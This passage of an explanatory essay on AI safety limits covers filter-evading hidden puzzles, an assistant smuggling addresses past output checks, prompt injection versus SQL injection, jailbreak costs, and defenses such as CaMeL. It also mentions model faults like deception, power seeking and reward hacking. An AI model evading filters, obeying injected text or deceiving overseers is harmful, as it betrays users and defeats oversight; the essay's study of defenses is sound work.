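4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the message from an innocent one.

This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe. It also assumes a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived, but answer that flaws that looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. That is a fair warning, although we would also need to know how many contrived-looking flaws never led to attacks.

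The result seems most relevant to models that users have reason to distrust, perhaps because a hostile group trained them. An ordinary model doesn't search every message for puzzles. An attacker could ask it to decode something, but the filter could then detect the instruction.

The shop could instead filter the assistant's output. Ball and colleagues also construct cases where this fails, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. In those cases the harm is hidden in the output and becomes apparent only in the outside world. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. For example, the shop could check every outgoing message against its address database. This would catch a careless assistant, but not one that was working with a thief and spelled out an address in the first letters of its sentences.

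Ball and colleagues draw a wider conclusion, that developers can't make an intelligent system safe by adding judgment from outside. One of their targets is a plan by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard capable AI agents with a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guard must be as intelligent as the agent. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. Perhaps the agent can do jobs that a system without goals can't. In any case, the theorem about prompts doesn't rule out guards that use as much computation as the model, or methods that examine the model's internal workings.

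### Facts that appear only once

Language models learn by predicting text, and a good predictor is calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated language model must make false statements at a predictable rate about arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

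The training text might mention many such lunches, a large share of them only once. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the share of facts that appear exactly once is close to the share of future text about facts the model never saw. A calibrated model must therefore assign about that much probability to unfamiliar lunches. It can't distinguish the ones that happened from the ones that didn't, and lunches that never happened vastly outnumber those that did, so nearly all the unfamiliar lunches it describes are false.

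In their simplest version, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{false statements} \ge \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first three terms are rates between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose there are a million documents, 40% of the facts appear once, and falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model must then get at least 39% of its factual statements of this kind wrong. If a model's miscalibration is 0.35 instead, the minimum drops to about 4%.

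Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that such errors are inevitable. Training after the prediction stage can reduce false statements by making the model less calibrated, and OpenAI's GPT-4 became less calibrated after such training in 2023. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to invent titles of published articles or get arithmetic wrong, because most titles appear many times in the training data and arithmetic follows rules. A model can also look facts up or decline to answer.

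*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound guarantees nothing when the training text is too large compared with the number of possible unseen statements. Assuming that the unseen statements are equally likely on average removes this problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to errors in general, including those of models that reason or search for information, and argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. In a small example from 2025, it asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got it right.

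A shop doesn't need its assistant to be perfectly calibrated in this sense. It would accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for fewer false statements about parcels, and the theorem allows that.

### Two kinds of fairness

People want predictions to be fair in two ways that can conflict. Many American courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica was right.

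The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Her argument needs four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, $p$, is the share of people who are arrested again.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who are arrested again.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of rearrested people whom the program didn't flag.
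- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who weren't rearrested but whom the program flagged anyway.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ are rearrested, and the program correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who weren't rearrested gives

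$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
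| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as high-risk as a harmless person in group B. The court could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20, matching group A's, by wrongly flagging 160 of its members instead of 40. But then a flag in group B would be correct only half the time, so a judge could no longer interpret flags the same way in both groups.

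Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result about risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same chance of rearrest in both groups, people who are rearrested should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who aren't. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or people in both groups are rearrested at the same rate.

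The conflict is between definitions, so better engineering can't remove it as long as predictions are imperfect and base rates differ, but it can make the conflict smaller. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the two false positive rates are 0.05 and 0.0125. Group A's rate is still four times as high, but the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to less than 4. Somebody still has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and a developer who just calls the software "fair" hides that decision.

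### Claims about alignment as a whole

Two papers from 2025 reach much broader conclusions. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that perfect AI safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for acting in the world. To teach a system those rules, Yao says, they would need examples covering every rule in every context, and nobody could choose these examples without already having a complete list of the rules.

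But people can supply good examples of a rule that they can't state. Someone who couldn't define fraud can still mark a thousand fraudulent emails, and a filter trained on them will catch many others, though it will also make mistakes. Few people expect perfection from examples alone, and Yao's argument is a reason not to expect it.

Yao adds five mathematical arguments. One is based on the number of ways a system could behave. A system that takes a four-bit input and answers yes or no could behave in 65,536 different ways. Yao assumes that only one of these is safe and concludes that safe systems are extremely rare. That assumption is wrong for most jobs. There are many harmless ways to greet a customer, for example. A rare behavior also isn't necessarily hard to build. Only one of the 65,536 behaviors correctly reports whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, and a beginner can build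 it from three logic gates.

Yao argues that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of all networks, so training would almost never find one. The proof defines a safety margin that changes smoothly as the network changes, then assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. That assumption fails for a network whose margin is above that level, because a small enough change leaves it above. All the networks close to such a network are therefore safe too, and together they have some volume. Yao also reports a simulation of 50,000 random policies, much simpler than real networks, in which 0.372%, or about 186, fell below a chosen hazard level. This suggests that such policies are rare, but it doesn't support the claim that safe networks have zero volume.

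Yao's argument about checking is better. Yao shows that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every possible system, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some systems could still be easy to check. Yao replies that the worst case is what matters, because a capable system with bad goals will search for the situations in which safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, but the theorem is about the hardest system to check, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check.

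Yao also says that the theorem covers the error rates that society will demand, such as one in a billion, but it applies only to rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the length of the input in bits. This limit is about one in a billion for a 30-bit input and less than one in $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit input. The proof therefore does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion for systems with longer inputs.

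Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, are more careful. They prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title, and they define each one:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

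The proof is based on a program, called Contrary, that asks the AI system whether Contrary will ever stop. If the system says yes, Contrary runs forever. If the system says anything else, Contrary stops at once. An accurate system can't say yes, because that would make its answer false. So Contrary will stop, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out. But the system can never say so, which means humans can solve a problem that it can't.

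The proof is valid, but it rules out something hardly anyone needs. By this definition, a system that cured every disease but failed on Contrary wouldn't have human-level reasoning. The same trick works on people. If Maria is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", both yes and no would be wrong. If she stays silent, her friend can see that the right answer is no, but nobody would conclude that Maria lacks human intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans are better in general, and they point out that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

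The result extends in ways that make it harder to dismiss. It covers problems with a time limit, so it doesn't depend on programs that could run forever. It also covers systems that give probabilities, which may be off by up to 25 percentage points. Another version concerns checking programs for harmful behavior, and could matter if developers use an AI system to approve programs that call that same system. The system will be unable to approve some harmless programs. But a cautious checker should return "don't know" in such a case, so developers would lose the use of a harmless program rather than cause an accident.

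### Proving one system safe

These theorems don't rule out designing a particular system so that people can prove it safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, proposes a three-part approach to doing this. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

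For the shop, the world model would describe the database, the assistant and every channel through which messages leave. The specification might be that no customer's address reaches anyone who hasn't logged in as that customer. If the verifier finds a proof, the shop has eliminated the leak under the stated conditions. If it doesn't, the shop redesigns the system, for instance by having ordinary software check the login before the assistant receives an address. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the verifier doesn't need to succeed with every design.

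Critics object that the proof is about the world model, and the model may be wrong. For example, customers might sometimes type their addresses into a notes field that the model leaves out. The assistant would then still leak addresses, even though the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson argued more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and nobody has such rules for biology or human behavior, so people shouldn't expect strong guarantees about AI's effects on the physical world.

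Ordinary software supports both sides. In 2009 a research team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification says. This showed that people can prove important properties of real software. But the proof assumed that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that steal secrets by measuring small differences in processor timing. A proof that doesn't model timing can't rule out such attacks.

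The objection is weakest when the specification is about things inside a computer, such as which program may read which table. It is much stronger for a requirement like "don't help anyone make a weapon", because nobody can write down everything that might help.

The proofs show that some requirements are impossible to meet. But most of these requirements are for one method that works on everything, or for achieving several goals at once, and people may be able to remove a harm without meeting them. The table groups the results by what they rule out.

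| Scope | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | Rice's theorem | A checker that is always right about every program | Proving particular programs safe; answering "don't know" |
| All systems | Ball and colleagues | A method that gives every model a reliable prompt filter much faster than the model | Filters for ordinary models; slower filters; looking inside the model |
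| All systems | Yao, on checking | A fast test of perfect safety for every system, unless a widely held conjecture is false | Systems designed to be easy to check; larger tolerances |
| All inputs | Wolf and colleagues | Good behavior on every prompt while a distinct bad source remains in the model | Removing the source; limiting prompts; intervening while the model runs |
| One combination of goals | Kalai and Vempala | Calibration together with very few false statements about arbitrary facts seen once | Giving up some calibration; looking facts up |
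| One combination of goals | Chouldechova; Kleinberg and colleagues | Several kinds of fairness at once, when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect | Choosing which kind to satisfy; making the gap smaller |
| One combination of goals | Panigrahy and Sharan | Accuracy, trust and success on every problem that humans can provably solve | Accurate, trusted systems that fail on some problems |

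## Why was SQL injection solved when prompt injection has not been?

Programmers know how to remove SQL injection from a program for good. Prompt injection looks like the same flaw, because in both cases a computer treats a stranger's text as a command. But nobody has a comparable fix for it, and some people who defend AI systems doubt there will ever be one.

### A customer named O'Brien

Programs send requests to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the online shop has a page where staff type a surname to find a customer's orders. A careless programmer might build each request by pasting the surname between two quotation marks. For a customer named Smith, the database receives this:

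`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the data begins and ends, and the database returns Smith's orders. Then somebody types O'Brien:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien for the closing quotation mark. It reads the surname as O and treats the rest of the name as instructions instead of data. The resulting command makes no sense, so the database returns an error. Mrs. O'Brien caused this by accident, but a malicious person could type something that did make sense as a command, and the database would carry it out.

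One repair is to clean the text first, for example by putting a backslash before every apostrophe. PHP, a programming language for websites, once did this automatically, but its developers removed the feature because of security concerns. CISA and the FBI (2024), in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, warn that cleaning is brittle and that attackers can often get around it. (CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency.) They recommend parameterized queries instead, which work in three steps:

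1. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database works out the structure of the command before it has received any surname.
3. The program sends the surname separately, and the database puts it in the gap.

The database finishes interpreting the command before it receives the surname, so nothing in the surname can change the command. It looks for a customer called O'Brien. If an attacker types a command instead of a surname, the database looks for a customer with that text as their surname and finds nobody. This works even if the shop didn't predict the attack and the database can't recognize it.

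This eliminates the flaw only if every query is built this way. A surname that one query stored safely can still change a command if another part of the program later pastes it in. The gap can also hold only a value, so if users may choose which table to search, the program has to pick the table's name from a fixed list.

### A known cure that spread slowly

Programmers were discussing SQL injection by the late 1990s, and MySQL, a widely used database, introduced a way to separate commands from data in 2004. Yet attacks peaked only around 2010, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 8, 2025). By then, many websites depended on SQL databases, and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

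Frameworks' safe defaults probably mattered more than the warnings. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), from the security firm NVISO, points out that programmers now write almost no applications entirely from scratch, and often use ready-made frameworks for tasks such as storing data. A programmer who uses a good framework can get parameterized queries without having heard of SQL injection.

Some software is still vulnerable to SQL injection. Nearly twenty years after MySQL introduced its fix, criminals used SQL injection against a file-transfer program. CISA and the FBI issued their warning after that attack. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites one security company's count of 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people affected.

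MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third. This doesn't necessarily contradict David C, because a ranking compares flaws with one another, so a flaw can climb while becoming rarer. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, described SQL injection in its own 2025 list as low in frequency and high in impact. Any programmer can eliminate SQL injection from a program, but some still don't.

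### Text without a gap to fill

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose the shop's assistant summarizes product reviews, and one reviewer writes "Please answer in rhyme." If the summary rhymes as a result, the reviewer has injected a prompt. A rhyme is harmless, but a reviewer could inject a harmful request the same way, and the assistant may be able to do more than write summaries.

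Current language models don't support the obvious remedy, a parameterized prompt that keeps the shop's instructions separate from the reviews. David C explains that a model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put labels around the reviews, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. They make the model less likely to follow instructions in the reviews, though nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

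Some developers try to train models to separate instructions from data. *AgentSys* (2026) describes methods that teach a model to follow instructions in one slot and ignore any that appear in a slot for data. Wolf and colleagues found that training in general makes bad behavior rarer without ruling it out, and the same limit applies here. *AgentSys* also argues that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. OpenAI's experience was partly different. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that smarter models became less vulnerable to crude commands, and that attackers responded with messages that resemble the tricks people use to deceive office workers.

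"Only the next token" doesn't prove that prompt injection can't be solved, and David C doesn't claim that it does. He writes that prompt injection "may never" have a complete remedy, and that there is a good chance it won't. How a model produces its output doesn't by itself limit how reliably it can distinguish a review from an order. A shop assistant hears customers and the manager through the same ears and rarely confuses them. Current models have no mechanism that guarantees the distinction, but researchers might one day design a kind of model that does.

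Even that model would face a difficulty that databases don't. A database never has a reason to execute a surname as a command, but the shop's owner might tell an assistant, "Do whatever the supplier's email asks." *AgentSys* treats the boundary between instructions and data as something to enforce, but here the owner wants the assistant to cross it. *AgentArmor* (2025) raises this case against designs that separate planning from execution, which can't serve a user who wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. Somebody would still have to decide which of the supplier's requests the owner meant to authorize.

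### The NCSC's advice

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than an attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. Since he doesn't think they can fix a language model in the same way, he advises them to make attacks less likely and less damaging:

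- Use ordinary software rules to restrict what the system can do. When a model reads somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level.
- Mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder, but don't rely on a list of forbidden phrases. Attackers can reword a request in endless ways.
- Keep detailed logs and investigate failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.
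- If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, consider not using a language model for the job.

He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Under his advice, the shop's assistant shouldn't be able to issue refunds if it reads strangers' reviews. It might still write a silly summary, which the shop can tolerate.

### A problem like fraud

Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a product it was selling. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of the problem makes it hard to give deterministic guarantees, meaning guarantees that hold every time.

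OpenAI responded by searching for weaknesses continuously. It trained a language model to act as an attacker. This model proposes a piece of text, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond. The attacking model then revises the text and tries again, several times. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that worked and uses them to improve its other safeguards. The attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning. In the terms used for the shop's leaks, prompt injection is a managed problem, because criminals would keep looking for new tricks if OpenAI stopped.

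The company also asked users to stay logged out of websites when they could, check the agent's requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks. This advice invites the complaint that calling a problem unsolvable shifts responsibility to users. It also has a practical weakness, because people who are tired or overloaded approve things they shouldn't, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

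By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage. It compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. An employer trains the worker to spot false stories, but also caps the refunds because it expects some lies to succeed. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, separate software can block the transmission or first show the user what would be sent.

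### How often attacks succeed now

Developers have made the models themselves much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, as a browser agent against an attacker who adapted to it. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

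OpenAI's figures from October 2026 are in the same range. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material, so nearly three in a hundred succeeded. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, but Gray Swan has since published a comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026) reports that attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and its Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models were close behind. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. The companies that build the best models know how to make successful injections rare, but a company that chooses its model by price may get almost no protection.

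How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's published results. Rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, and a zero in one setting is weak evidence about another. Published defenses have also done much worse against attackers who adapted to them. By July 2026, OpenAI had found that its latest models scored too high on the common robustness tests for the tests to tell them apart, so it trained a stronger automated attacker (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

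A rate of 2% is a great improvement but still very different from what a parameterized query provides. If a thief sends the same message to 1,000 people whose agents each have a 2% chance of following it, about 20 of the agents will follow it. The thief can then study those 20 cases to write a better message, whereas someone who types commands into a properly built surname box learns nothing useful.

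### Restricting the system around the model

Developers can get the stronger kind of protection without fixing the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Each design restricts what the agent can do, and most still leave hostile text with some influence.

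| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | At most, cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside text | Change the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
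| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Make the reading model return a wrong value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text, and ordinary software runs it | Change the contents of a message |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect what the system looks up |

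The code-then-execute design comes from Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who published a system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent to send today's orders to the warehouse manager. The model writes something like this before it has seen a single order:

```
orders = read_orders(today)
table = reading_model("Put these orders in a table", orders)
send_email(table, warehouse_manager)
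```

A delivery note in one of the orders might contain a hidden instruction. The reading model may follow it and produce a bad table, so the manager could receive nonsense. But the reading model has no tools, and the program already fixes the recipient and the list of steps, so the note cannot add a step that sends the customer list to somebody else. CaMeL also restricts where each piece of data may go, using rules derived only from the owner's request.

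This design applies the idea behind parameterized queries to the whole system. The system sets the command before it receives the untrusted data, so the data can supply a value but can't change the command. The model that reads the data is still just as easy to confuse, but its mistakes no longer lead to the forbidden action. So a failure can be eliminated from a sufficiently restricted system even if it can't be eliminated from one of the system's components.

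Disconnecting the shop's assistant from the address database is a simple restriction of this kind. The assistant could still be useful as an action selector that chooses between sending a link to the login page, showing the returns policy and calling a member of staff. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar design for customer service chatbots.

This is consistent with OpenAI's position, because a browser agent has to read whatever page comes up and decide what to do next, which these designs forbid. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model, and ask instead which useful agents people can build safely today.

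The restrictions can make agents much less useful, and partial versions may not work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, tested two controls of this general type on agents that work through a command line. One was a CaMeL-style control that kept only CaMeL's rules about data. The other, Progent, limits an agent's privileges. Neither clearly reduced successful injections. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured, while the CaMeL-style control reduced it less. Of the added defenses, only a model trained to resist injection measurably improved security.

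*INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. The result does not refute CaMeL, because the simplified version left out the separation between the program and the reading model, and CaMeL's guarantee depends on that separation. But many developers will be tempted to leave it out too, since the full design is harder to fit around an existing agent.

The slow adoption of parameterized queries makes the history of SQL injection look like a less encouraging precedent for prompt injection. Programmers needed many years to adopt them widely, even though they take nothing away from the user. A shop's search page still finds every customer, and it now also handles names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien. A restricted agent, however, refuses jobs that an unrestricted one would at least attempt, so its users have a reason to switch the restrictions off.

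## Which kinds of harm have become rarer or harder to cause, and why?

Prompt injection succeeds less often than it used to, although nobody can yet rule it out. Other kinds of harm have changed by very different amounts, and at least one seems to have grown. Researchers measure these changes in different units (hours, dollars and percentages), so comparing their causes is more useful than comparing their sizes.

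### Getting past safeguards against misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way to get past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so whoever finds one can reuse it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs experts to look for such weaknesses before criminals do. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the work had become harder. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the later system's safeguards took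 more than 7 hours and a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

That is a factor of about 40, but it comes from two systems, and progress elsewhere was much slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (the people who play the attackers), reported that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The model and the attackers were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the thirtyfold difference.

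One likely explanation is that developers had concentrated on biology. Some safeguards, such as a program that detects questions about pathogens, protect against only one category of harm. The institute adds that a category with few innocent uses may be easier to defend. A developer can block most questions about making a virus more dangerous without annoying many customers, but blocking questions about software flaws would annoy security engineers.

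Greater capability doesn't seem to be the cause. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because models get smarter. The institute attributes the differences mostly to the effort and money that companies put into defenses. Its judgment deserves weight because it has worked closely with several of those companies, but it didn't publish a similar calculation for spending.

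A comparison from July 2026 points the same way. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its researchers ran the same automated attacks against four models:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
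|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all domains tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", because other developers already use defenses against every weakness it found. This persuasively explains why some models are less secure than others, but it doesn't show that anyone can fix the weaknesses that remain in the most secure ones.

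Experts can still find universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems. In May, Davies's team got hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). FAR.AI's results are compatible with the institute's, because its estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools and it withheld some attacks.

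Misuse through jailbreaks is a managed problem. If somebody spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. The hours needed to find a jailbreak therefore matter less if the developer is slow to respond. Developers of open-weight models can't respond at all, because people run their own copies and can switch off the safeguards.

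The method closest to elimination is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that someone might be able to restore the ability through further training.

Even imperfect safeguards can delay harm. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities will probably reach people who use no safeguards. The institute argues that strong defenses on the leading models delay this, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

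### Faults that training can repair

Many failures happen without an attacker. For example, a model may agree with a user's mistake or claim that a document contains something it doesn't. Researchers can reproduce these failures at will, which makes them good candidates for fixing one at a time.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work on ten faults. Two of them, jailbreaks and prompt injection, involve an attacker.

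| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in material it reads |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false |
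| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated the same cycle many times:

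1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a way of training the fault out of a small open-weight model.
2. A monitor checked the agent's code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see.

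The score was the share of the distance to perfection that the training had covered:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model answered honestly in 60% of test cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that failed to improve on one benchmark would score zero. The lower score for uneven results mattered because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

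With several benchmarks, the improvement did carry over. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. A method didn't count if it significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

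Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year, had published on at least one of the faults, and had up to eight hours to design a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic, which employs two of the three authors.

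The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. The result is good evidence that automated trial and error works on these faults, but weak evidence that the agents produce better ideas than people. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in 30 further runs.

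"Mitigated" here means reduced, not eliminated. If a model deceives people in 40 of 100 test cases and training cuts that by 85%, it still deceives them in 6. Nobody has removed the cause by design, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The result is closer to reducing a failure to a threshold than to eliminating it, although nobody set the threshold beforehand.

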